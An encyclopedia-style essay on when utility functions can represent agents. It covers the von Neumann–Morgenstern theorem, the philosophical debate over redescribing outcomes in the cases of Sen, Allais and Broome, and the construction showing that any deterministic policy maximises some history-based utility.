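# Whether a utility function can represent agents that do not maximise expected utility

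## What it means to represent an agent by a utility function

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. It assigns each outcome a probability, which measures how likely the outcome is, and a utility, which measures how much the agent values it. The agent is usually a person but can be a firm or a computer program. It prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this sort in 1738 to explain why people will pay only a small sum for a gamble whose average monetary payout is infinite. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which patterns of preference the rule fits.

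Many agents have preferences that are cyclic, incomplete, or sensitive to risk in ways that no probability-weighted average of utilities can reproduce. Theorists have extended the utility framework to such agents in several ways. Whether these extensions still have any substance depends on what it means for an agent that does maximise expected utility to have a utility function.

### From a table of choices to numbers

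Suppose that three people compare holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, two at a time.

| Pair | Dora prefers | Emil prefers | Frida prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok | (cannot compare them) |
| Bangkok, Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Cardiff |

The numbers 0 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 2 for Cardiff summarise Dora's column, because in every row she prefers the city with the larger number. No numbers can summarise Emil's column, because Bangkok's number would have to exceed Amsterdam's, Cardiff's would have to exceed Bangkok's, and Amsterdam's would have to exceed Cardiff's, which would make Amsterdam's number larger than itself. Numbers cannot summarise Frida's column either, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Any numbers for Amsterdam and Bangkok would therefore imply that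 she is indifferent between them or prefers one to the other, and neither is true.

Emil violates transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Frida violates completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. If the list of options is finite, a utility function that ranks them correctly exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list, itself included, that the agent finds no better than it. For Dora, this yields 1, 2 and 3.

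These numbers represent only the order of the options, so Dora's could as well be 0, 1 and 500. Economists call such a function an ordinal utility. Averaging its values makes no sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows with an example. Suppose two options have ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and two others have 0 and 5. An even chance of either option in the first pair averages 3, while an even chance of either in the second averages 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the order of all four options, so the numbers still represent the same preferences among them, but the second average rises to 5 and is now higher than the first.

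### Three claims behind one phrase

People who say that an agent "has a utility function" may mean any of three things. One is the ordinal claim just described, that some function ranks the options.

The expected-utility claim concerns lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It holds that one function *u* on the outcomes ranks all lotteries by its expected value,

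EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. This is far bolder than the ordinal claim. There are infinitely many lotteries over three cities, yet once Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, the single number for Bangkok settles how the agent ranks every one of them. An agent of whom the claim is true is an expected-utility maximiser.

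Finally, someone may mean only that *some* formula with utilities in it fits the agent's choices. For example, a cautious traveller might value a lottery at half its expected utility plus half the utility of its worst possible outcome. Suppose the utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Bangkok for certain is worth 0.75, while an 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth only 0.4, so the traveller chooses Bangkok. If the chances of Bangkok and Cardiff are both halved, with Amsterdam otherwise, a 50% chance of Bangkok is worth 0.1875 and a 40% chance of Cardiff is worth 0.2, so the traveller switches to Cardiff.

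The traveller does not maximise expected utility, even though the formula contains a utility function. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, maximising expected utility while choosing Bangkok over the 80% chance would require a utility for Bangkok above 0.8, but the second choice requires one below 0.8. So we cannot infer that an agent maximises expected utility just because a formula with utilities in it represents their choices. What we can infer depends on how freely we may choose the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) classifies the rivals to expected utility theory by which part or parts of the theory they replace or extend, whether the utility function, the probability function or the rule for combining them.

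### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered the question of when the expected-utility claim is true. Write L ≽ M when the agent prefers L to M or is indifferent, and write pL + (1 − p)N for the mixture that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The theorem assumes that the agent has attitudes to all such mixtures, and that only the final probabilities matter, so that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts the same as the one-stage lottery it boils down to. The four axioms are these:

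- **Completeness.** For all lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p, from 0 to 1, at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- **Independence.** For every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This function is unique except for its scale and zero point, since another function represents the same preferences in this way if and only if it equals a·*u* + b, for some positive number a and some number b.

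Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. It also rules out lexicographic preferences, on which any gain in one good outweighs every loss in another. Some people object to continuity because they think they would refuse any gamble between death and ten dollars, however small the chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

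Most of what follows depends on independence, and its "if and only if" matters. Some statements of the axiom contain only the forward half, which allows an agent who strictly prefers Cardiff for certain to everything else and is indifferent among all other lotteries between Cardiff and Amsterdam, including Amsterdam for certain. This agent also satisfies the other three axioms, but it does not maximise expected utility, because an expected-utility maximiser who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam must prefer a 60% chance of Cardiff to a 50% chance. The backward half excludes this agent because, being indifferent between Amsterdam and an even chance of either city, it would have to be indifferent between the two cities themselves.

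The proof also provides a way to measure utilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) describes a method that assigns utility 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If Dora is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, her best outcome, and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, her worst, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

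Dora might now be offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, she can replace Bangkok with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility is also 3/8. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and Dora prefers the bigger chance. So she should prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff to the even chance of Bangkok, even if nobody has ever asked her about either.

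If the scale ran from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would be at 4, which is 4 × 3/4 + 1. The two scales are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. On both, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third as large as the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, and the measurement establishes only such ratios of differences. It gives no meaning to "twice as much utility", or to the claim that Cardiff would please Dora more than it would please someone else. Her scale might run from misery to bliss and another person's from bad to slightly less bad, even if their preferences between lotteries were identical.

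All this assumes that the probabilities are given. Leonard Savage (1954) instead started from preferences between acts, whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world. He placed conditions on those preferences, including a counterpart of independence that he called the sure-thing principle. From preferences that meet these conditions, he derived a unique probability for each event and a utility function whose scale and zero point are again arbitrary.

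### The as-if reading

The theorem shows that the preferences of an agent who satisfies the axioms fit the expected utility formula, whether or not the agent stores utilities and multiplies them by probabilities. A program that looks up each answer in a long enough list could fit the formula perfectly.

Thoma stresses in *Decision Theory* that an agent who can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser may also be represented in other ways. Dora's preferences, for example, also fit a formula that replaces each utility *u* with 2 to the power *u*, which gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok about 1.68 and Cardiff 2. It then raises each of these numbers to the power of its probability and multiplies the results, whereas expected utility multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results. Both formulas rank every lottery the same way, so Dora's preferences cannot reveal whether she adds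 or multiplies, and most likely she does neither.

Philosophers disagree about what utility is. In Thoma's terms, realists take it to be a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, which preferences help to measure, while constructivists take it to be a convenient summary of the preferences themselves. For a constructivist, it is odd to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, because an agent who satisfies the axioms already does so by acting on its preferences, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise.

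The dispute matters for agents who break the axioms. A realist can say that Emil wants each city to some degree but fails to choose accordingly. A constructivist has to find a new formula to represent his choices, redescribe his options, or stop talking about his utilities. Most extensions of the framework attempt one of the first two. Like the standard theorem, they do not establish that an agent computes anything.

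On the as-if reading, a utility function can still be used to predict an agent's preferences. Dora's indifference between Bangkok and one lottery implied a ranking of all the lotteries over three cities, and she might turn out not to have that ranking.

### Empirical content

The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations that it rules out. Expected-utility theory, applied to holidays with the three cities as the only outcomes, rules out the cautious traveller's pair of choices, which closely resembles the choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Each choice alone is consistent with some utility for Bangkok, but no utility is consistent with both. When utilities are free to vary, a single choice between two lotteries can hardly ever contradict the theory, so its content lies in the combinations of choices that it rules out.

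Many economists treat preferring one option to another as the same thing as choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that completeness then holds automatically if the agent has to choose. If Frida is pressed to choose between Amsterdam and Bangkok, whichever she names counts as her preference. No behaviour could violate the axiom, so its truth reveals nothing about her. If preference is instead a judgement about which option is better, her hesitation is a counterexample.

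So the wording of an axiom does not settle its content, which also depends on how one connects the axiom to observation. Outcomes raise the same difficulty. Thoma warns that even a circle of preferences like Emil's can disappear if one may distinguish outcomes as finely as one likes, for instance by treating Amsterdam when Bangkok was available as a different outcome from Amsterdam when Cardiff was. A representation that covers more agents is worth having only if it does not achieve this by ruling out less and less, and one can try to measure how much it rules out.

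Five kinds of agent are hard to fit into the framework. A cyclic agent, like Emil, has preferences that form a loop. An undecided agent, like Frida, neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Sartre describes a young man torn in this way between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. A risk-sensitive agent cares about the spread of a lottery's outcomes, or about the worst of them, in a way that no expected utility captures. Ordinary caution with money does not qualify, because a utility that rises ever more slowly with wealth accounts for it. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on a coin it has tossed thousands of times than on one it has tossed twice, even if it thinks both are probably fair. A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computation, so it may miss the option it would have preferred on further thought.

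Readers may wrongly take that last word to refer to bounded utility functions, which have an upper limit. An agent who maximises the expected value of such a function satisfies all four axioms and is still an expected-utility maximiser. Every utility function has a highest value when there are finitely many outcomes, so a limit matters only where utilities could otherwise grow forever. Consider a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. McGee has argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that utility functions ought to be bounded, which would rule out such games.

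## Describing the outcomes more finely

Whether an agent breaks an axiom depends on which outcomes we count as the same. Redescription splits one outcome into two, so choices that seemed to conflict turn out to involve different outcomes. The expected-utility formula doesn't change. Philosophers use redescription far more than economists do, mainly to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality. When a sensible person seems to break an axiom, these philosophers suspect that the options were misdescribed.

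### Cake, holidays and lotteries

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a guest who gets first pick from a plate of cake. She takes the small slice when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. No utility function over slices fits her, not even an ordinal one, because it would have to rank the small slice above the medium one to fit her first choice and below it to fit her second. She violates what economists call the contraction property, which requires an agent that chooses an option from a menu to also choose it from any shorter menu that still contains it.

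A polite guest who never takes the largest slice may choose a small slice over a medium one, but choose the medium one when a large slice is also available. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, show how to include her politeness in the description of the outcomes. Taking the medium slice and leaving the next person only a small one is then a different outcome from taking the medium slice and leaving a large one. She can prefer the small slice to the medium one when taking the medium leaves only a small slice, and prefer the medium when it leaves a large one, without contradicting herself.

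In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine. Here too one can split the outcome of having tea into tea where nobody offers cocaine and tea where somebody does.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) examines the case of Maurice, a traveller invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay in. (Refusing them for Rome strikes him as cultured.) His preferences form a loop, like Emil's, but he can give a reason for each. We can remove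 the loop by splitting "home" into two outcomes according to what he refused. He then ranks home after refusing Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this order.

In Allais's example, an agent makes two choices between lotteries, with prizes in millions of French francs. It first chooses between 100 for certain and a gamble that pays 500 with a 10% chance, 100 with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. It then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. We can determine the outcome of all four options by drawing one of a hundred numbered balls.

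| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure thing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice: 11% ticket | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: 10% ticket | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% ticket in the second. The certain 100 million is worth keeping when the alternative carries even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second choice the agent will probably get nothing either way, so it may as well try for the larger prize.

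No utilities for the three sums of money fit this pair. If the agent maximises expected utility, taking the sure thing implies

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking the 10% ticket implies

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

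0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100),

which is the first result reversed. The table shows where the conflict comes from. Within each choice the two options differ only on balls 1 to 11, and on those balls the second choice repeats the first. Independence tells the agent to ignore what the two options have in common. (Strictly, once we list outcomes ball by ball, the relevant axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the two are mathematically distinct, although philosophers usually treat them as one in this example.)

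If the agent chose the gamble and drew ball 11, it would leave with nothing when it could have had 100 million for certain, and would bitterly regret its choice. If it drew ball 11 after choosing the 10% ticket, it would regret its choice much less, because most of the other balls would have paid nothing as well. So we redescribe the zero in the gamble's row as "0 with regret" and give it its own utility, r. Choosing the sure thing now implies only that 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 r, which is consistent with the second choice if r is low enough.

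How low r must be depends on the other utilities. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2. The 10% ticket is then worth 0.12 and the 11% ticket 0.11, which matches the preference of Allais's agent. The sure thing is worth 1 and the gamble 1.01 + 0.01r, so the agent prefers the sure thing only if r is below −1. The regret would have to lower utility by more than 100 million francs would raise it. If that seems too much, we can set u(500) at 1.11, and then r only has to be below −0.1.

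### The charge of emptiness

People were suspicious early on of so much freedom to adjust the numbers. Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, complained in 1968 that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1975 that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences in a way that satisfies the axioms. The theory then can't be used to predict what people will do or to advise them.

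Filipović shows how to turn the split Thoma warned about into a ranking for any loop of three. Emil's ranking would have "Amsterdam when the alternative is Cardiff" at the top, then Cardiff, then Bangkok, and "Amsterdam when the alternative is Bangkok" at the bottom. This makes his preferences transitive, and we can do it without knowing anything else about him.

Describing outcomes more finely may seem fair to Maurice, but the same method works equally well for Herb, an investor whom Filipović invents. Herb wants only the highest return on his money. Yet he hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, likes buying them when the alternative is Renault, and prefers Renault to Volkswagen. These preferences have nothing to do with returns. If splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes, one for each alternative, makes Herb rational, it is hard to see how anyone could be irrational.

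This problem matters most to those who agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational in itself and that rationality excludes only inconsistent combinations of preferences. If one can describe every combination as consistent, then on this view rationality excludes nothing. Broome used the problem to argue against the Humean view. He claimed that transitivity is empty unless rationality sometimes requires indifference, and so forbids certain preferences whatever else the agent prefers.

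The economist Paul Anand instead argues in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993) that rationality does not necessarily require transitive preferences. In 1990 he had offered a proof that one can redescribe any intransitive behaviour as transitive, and any transitive behaviour as intransitive.

As an example of the reverse direction, suppose Dora ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and receives her offers in coloured envelopes. She takes Bangkok in a red envelope over Amsterdam in a blue one, then Cardiff in blue over Bangkok in green, then Cardiff in green over Amsterdam in red. If we describe the options by colour, she has chosen red over blue, blue over green and green over red. We would dismiss this description because Dora cares about cities and not envelopes. But we can't learn that from her three choices, so anyone who tests transitivity has to decide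 beforehand what she cares about.

### When one outcome may become two

Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding when to split an outcome. Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice might rationally prefer one way of staying at home to another because one is cowardly, in which case the rule counts them as different outcomes. The rule does not split the outcome in which Herb gets a Fiat, because he has no good reason to change his mind about Fiat when Volkswagen is on the list.

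It is hard to say which differences justify splitting one outcome into two. Filipović changes Maurice's reason slightly. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit real ones. If feeling silly justifies a split, we would need to explain why Herb's hatred does not, since both are bad feelings that a particular alternative provokes. But denying that it justifies a split leaves us to explain why Maurice should ignore something that matters to him.

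Dreier (1996), who hopes to save the Humean view, raises another difficulty for Broome's rule in *Rational preference*. We can often invent a preference that would make someone's choices reasonable, but that does not show that the person has it. A guest who takes the small slice and later the medium one may never have thought about manners. If so, her choices are inconsistent, even though politeness would have explained them.

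Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that some restriction is necessary but thinks Broome chose the wrong one. Suppose two outcomes are so unlike that rationality forbids both preferring one and being indifferent between them, as Frida might claim about Amsterdam and Bangkok. Broome's rule would treat them as a single outcome, because no preference between them is rational. Gustafsson would therefore treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule distinguishes Amsterdam from Bangkok, but it still relies on a judgement about when rationality requires indifference.

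Another rule distinguishes two outcomes if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The philosopher Lara Buchak extracts this rule from Dreier's work. It handles the guest who never thought about manners, but applying it requires finding out what the agent prefers. Dreier suggests asking. Baccelli and Mongin agree that this could work for a polite guest but doubt that it would work for Allais's agent, who may say that it feared regret without ever having thought of ball 11 as paying two different kinds of zero. Fear of regret could influence its preferences in many ways, and only some of them correspond to that distinction.

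Dreier also argues that transitivity still places some constraint on preferences after an outcome is split. Maurice prefers home after refusing Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must prefer home after refusing Rome to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if he stays at home instead of climbing, he has refused the mountains. But Dreier thinks that Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and say whether he would prefer it to climbing. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even on the finer description.

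Filipović grants that such imaginary preferences make sense but denies that they help, because Herb can have them too. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well say that he prefers Fiat-offered-with-Renault to Volkswagen. His answers would then be fully consistent, but his investments would look no more sensible than before.

The third rule, which Buchak attributes to Philip Pettit, is to distinguish outcomes if and only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule. Sen's tea-drinker prefers tea in a house without cocaine because cocaine shocks her. We distinguish the same outcomes, and need the same evidence about her, whether we ask what she prefers or which properties she dislikes.

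Baccelli and Mongin think the rule of actual preferences is the best of the three, and that Broome's rule can replace it where the agent's reason is obvious and asking would be impractical. Filipović is more pessimistic about all such rules. If the agent's own interests decide when to split an outcome, then those interests determine what the outcomes are as well as how they rank. An agent that ranks one outcome in two different places always has some reason for doing so, and that reason justifies a split. If something other than the agent's interests decides, we need a theory of which preferences are reasonable, and rationality is no longer a matter of consistency alone. The second option seems more honest, since most people who accept Maurice's split and reject Herb's already rely on such a theory.

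### From a relabelled outcome to a theory

Baccelli and Mongin argue that people searching for rules overlook a more basic problem. The rules are applied to each redescription as it stands, but most redescriptions are only sketches. The one for Allais's choices is incomplete because it adds regret only to ball 11. An agent who took the sure 100 million and then drew one of balls 1 to 10 would have missed 500 million, and might also regret that. Once we add every regret the story implies, we can't tell which option is better without specifying how much each regret matters.

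Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription saves the axioms only trivially. The contraction property compares a menu with a shorter menu drawn from it. After the split, the guest's two menus have no option in common, so the property does not apply to her. Similarly, the sure-thing principle applies to Allais's agent only if the gamble and the 10% ticket pay the same on balls 1 to 11, and "0 with regret" ensures that they do not. In their view, if the axiom captures rational choice and the agent is rational, the axiom and the agent's first choice should together imply the second. They compare the usual redescriptions to dismissing a failed experiment because the conditions were wrong, which may be correct but leaves the result unexplained.

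Their last complaint is that philosophers redescribe outcomes without consulting economists' existing theories of politeness, regret and disappointment. They propose to test a redescription by using these theories to develop it and seeing whether the other faults disappear.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura (2009) add to standard choice theory a function that lists the options a norm forbids in each menu. Baccelli and Mongin restate the contraction property for this setting. Roughly, suppose every option permitted in one menu is also permitted in a second. If the agent chooses an option from the second menu that is permitted in the first, the agent must also choose it from the first. Sen's guest satisfies this condition, but only because politeness forbids the medium slice when the other slice is small, so the condition again does not apply. Bossert (2001) treats the tea-drinker's options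 as sets of possible outcomes. "Going to tea" covers both kinds of house until the offer of cocaine shows which kind it is. This also gives her a consistent ranking and leaves the contraction property with nothing to exclude. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that in Sen's cases redescription connects with existing theory and preserves the axiom, though still trivially.

Regret measured ball by ball cannot explain Allais's choices. Suppose the agent chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, and measures regret on each ball by the utility it missed. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 for the three sums, the sure thing's greatest regret is 0.2, on balls 1 to 10, and the gamble's is 1, on ball 11, so the agent takes the sure thing. In the second choice the greatest regrets are again 0.2 for the 11% ticket and 1 for the 10% ticket, so the agent takes the 11% ticket, whereas Allais's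 pattern requires the 10% ticket. Any theory that compares the options ball by ball gives the same regrets in both choices, because the two options in each choice pay the same on balls 12 to 100. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory does reproduce Allais's choices, but only on the assumption that each option has its own draw.

Disappointment works differently, because the agent compares what it got with what the same option might have paid on another ball. In David Bell's theory, disappointment grows with the gap between the payment and the option's average payment. The gamble pays 139 million on average and the 10% ticket 50 million, so getting nothing from the gamble disappoints more. Suppose that the utilities of the three sums are 0, 1 and 1.55, and that falling short of the average by 11, 39, 50 and 139 million costs 0.01, 0.04, 0.05 and 2. After averaging over the balls,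 the sure thing is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.99, while the 10% ticket is worth 0.11 and the 11% ticket about 0.10. These are Allais's choices. (Baccelli and Mongin compare the options by their worst results instead of averaging. That rule would actually select the 11% ticket, whose worst result falls short by only 11 million, but their conclusion does not depend on it.)

The value the agent places on a payment for one ball now depends on the payments for the others, so the agent violates the sure-thing principle. They therefore pose a dilemma, since a theory of regret that works ball by ball satisfies the axiom but doesn't produce Allais's choices, while a theory of disappointment produces his choices but violates the axiom. They consider this a worse failure than Sen's case, where the axiom at least held trivially. They are less critical of a redescription of Ellsberg's bets on an urn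 of unknown composition, which changes the states as well as the outcomes.

The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because it rests on reading the axiom as a claim about sums of money. A defender of redescription can reply that the axiom is about outcomes such as "nothing, when the average was 139 million", and that the averages above are expected utilities over those outcomes. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to have preferences about every lottery over these outcomes, including one that yields "nothing, when the average was 139 million" for certain. That lottery is impossible, because a lottery that is certain to pay nothing also pays nothing on average. As with Maurice, the finer description restores the axioms by extending them to choices that nobody could face.

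### How much an outcome should include

Filipović proposes giving up the finer descriptions and defining an outcome as something an agent can have regardless of what it refused. A stolen hundred dollars may still differ from a hundred dollars received as a gift, but staying home is the same outcome whether Maurice turned down Rome or the mountains. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive. Filipović considers them rational, so he concludes that transitivity cannot be a universal requirement of rationality. He suggests that agents like Maurice might reasonably take the first acceptable option they meet.

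One of his reasons concerns the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it could have kept. Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. Then someone offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays once more and ends up with his original ticket and less money. Broome replied that this is like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer turns a comfortable stay at home into a cowardly one. Filipović points out that the trader knows nothing that Maurice does not. If Maurice can lose money in this way even when his preferences over finely described outcomes are transitive, then the danger of losing money cannot be the reason those preferences must be transitive.

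Others think an outcome should include whatever matters to the agent. Mamou, whose position Filipović discusses, argues that decision theory presupposes a description that already contains everything relevant, so an agent cannot rescue its preferences by adding details afterwards. A separate theory must determine which description is complete, and decision theory is used only to judge consistency once that description is in place. Filipović replies that this does not exclude Herb. Herb cares a great deal whether Fiat appears beside Renault or Volkswagen, so a complete description of his options would include this from the start.

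Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts this consequence. He thinks the dispute is largely verbal, because economists and philosophers mean different things by utility. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so it helps them to assume that people attach utility to goods and money, however they came by them. This assumption sometimes fails, because people also care about politeness, fairness and regret. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to pursue goals in the light of information. For them, a utility function represents everything the agent ultimately cares about, and there was never any reason to start with sums of money and treat everything else as a redescription. One could treat every outcome as a complete possible world, including everything that would be true if the agent chose the option.

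On this view there should be no substantial limit on splitting outcomes. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers one thing to another, although rationality requires indifference between them, and who pays to get it. Under the rules of Broome and Gustafsson, both things have the same utility, so she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays. Schwarz thinks she does exactly what she should, given what she wants, but that her preference is irrational. He has little interest in connecting his view with economists' theories of regret or disappointment, which he thinks allow an agent too narrow a range of goals. If he wanted to predict behaviour, he would try to keep the expected-utility formula and restrict the utility function, as Richard Pettigrew has done with Buchak's theory of risk. He allows that changing the formula may be more convenient for some purposes.

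Schwarz concedes that the formula by itself then predicts nothing, because whatever an agent does, we can imagine that its only goal was to do that. On his account, Allais's choices refute only the combination of expected-utility theory and the claim that the agent cares only about money. Predictions have to come from claims about what the agent cares about, and some redescriptions supply such claims. For example, if we say that Sen's guest likes cake but never wants the largest slice, we can predict that she will take the second largest of four, and she may prove us wrong. We can't predict her choice from a third plate if we say only that the medium slice was a different outcome on each of the first two.

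## Letting utility depend on the whole history of behaviour

Schwarz remarked that whatever an agent does, we can imagine that doing it was the agent's only goal. We can make this idea mathematically exact by taking outcomes to be histories, meaning full sequences of an agent's observations and actions. For any agent that does not act at random, we can then write down a utility function that fits its behaviour, without knowing what the agent wants or how it works. AI researchers have argued about this result for years, because some of them hoped to predict how very capable machines will behave from the claim that such machines maximise expected utility.

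### A utility function for any policy

Suppose an agent acts T times and receives an observation after each action. A complete history is then a list

h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

and the environment determines how probable each observation is, given everything that happened before it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history so far. Take any policy π that always prescribes a single action, and define

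U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The policy π maximises the expected value of U in every environment. An agent that follows π always takes the prescribed action, whatever it has observed, so every history that can occur has utility 1. The expected utility is therefore 1, and no other policy can do better because no history has a utility above 1.

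Most other policies do worse than π. A policy's expected utility is the probability that its actions match π's throughout, so an agent with a 10% chance of departing from π at some point gets 0.9. To tie with π, another policy must match it after every history that can occur in that environment.

A robot can twitch or keep still, and it can see whether a lamp is on. Over two steps there are 16 possible histories, since each step has two possible actions and two possible observations. The robot always twitches, so U is 1 for the four histories with two twitches and 0 for the other twelve. If the lamp has a 30% chance of being on at each step, whatever else happens, those four histories have probabilities 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49, and the robot's expected utility is their sum, 1. A robot with a 10% chance of keeping still at each step would have an expected utility of 0.81.

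Maximising U does not show that the robot wants to twitch. If a full battery lasts for 100 twitches and recharging takes one step, a robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible over 200 steps would pause once to recharge and twitch 199 times. The twitching robot instead sends its motors the same command at every step, so it runs out of power after 100 twitches. Yet its policy is the one that maximises U, because a single pause would reduce U to 0.

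Some versions of the construction instead award one point for every step on which the action matches the policy, and add up the points. This can fail when an action ends the process. Suppose the policy is for the agent to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is still on, to wave at every later step. Over ten steps, an agent that switches itself off earns one point, while an agent that stays on and then waves earns nine. The all-or-nothing function avoids this because later matches can't make up for a departure from the policy.

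### Choices without preferences

The construction fits a policy, which is much less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides. The cautious traveller, whose formula gives extra weight to a lottery's worst outcome, takes Bangkok for certain over an 80% chance of Cardiff, but a 40% chance of Cardiff over a 50% chance of Bangkok. These choices are part of a policy, so his behaviour maximises some function U. But U is 1 whether his 40% ticket takes him to Cardiff or leaves him in Amsterdam, since he made the prescribed choice either way. U therefore does not represent his preferences, because he prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

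To represent the traveller's preferences in the theorem's sense, a utility function would have to rank all lotteries over histories. There could be three histories in which he does exactly the same things and a travel agent sends him to Amsterdam, Bangkok or Cardiff. If he applies his usual formula to lotteries over these histories, he violates independence as before.

But he could never reveal this violation through his choices. If someone offered him two lotteries over complete histories, his answer would be an action, so it would have to appear in those histories. Maurice's preference for staying at home without cowardice over mountaineering was also impossible to reveal, since nobody could offer him that choice. The function U has to match only the choices an agent can make, and each of those occurs at its own point in a history, so it can't conflict with any other.

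Agents that randomise are harder to represent as expected-utility maximisers. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the value of choosing between two options at random is the weighted average of their values. This average can't exceed the larger value, so an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the better option.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who does. She has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. If outcomes record only who gets the treat, her indifference implies that u(Abigail) = u(Benjamin), and so

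EU(coin) = ½ u(Abigail) + ½ u(Benjamin) = u(Abigail).

The coin is then exactly as good as giving the treat to Abigail outright, and the formula can't make it better.

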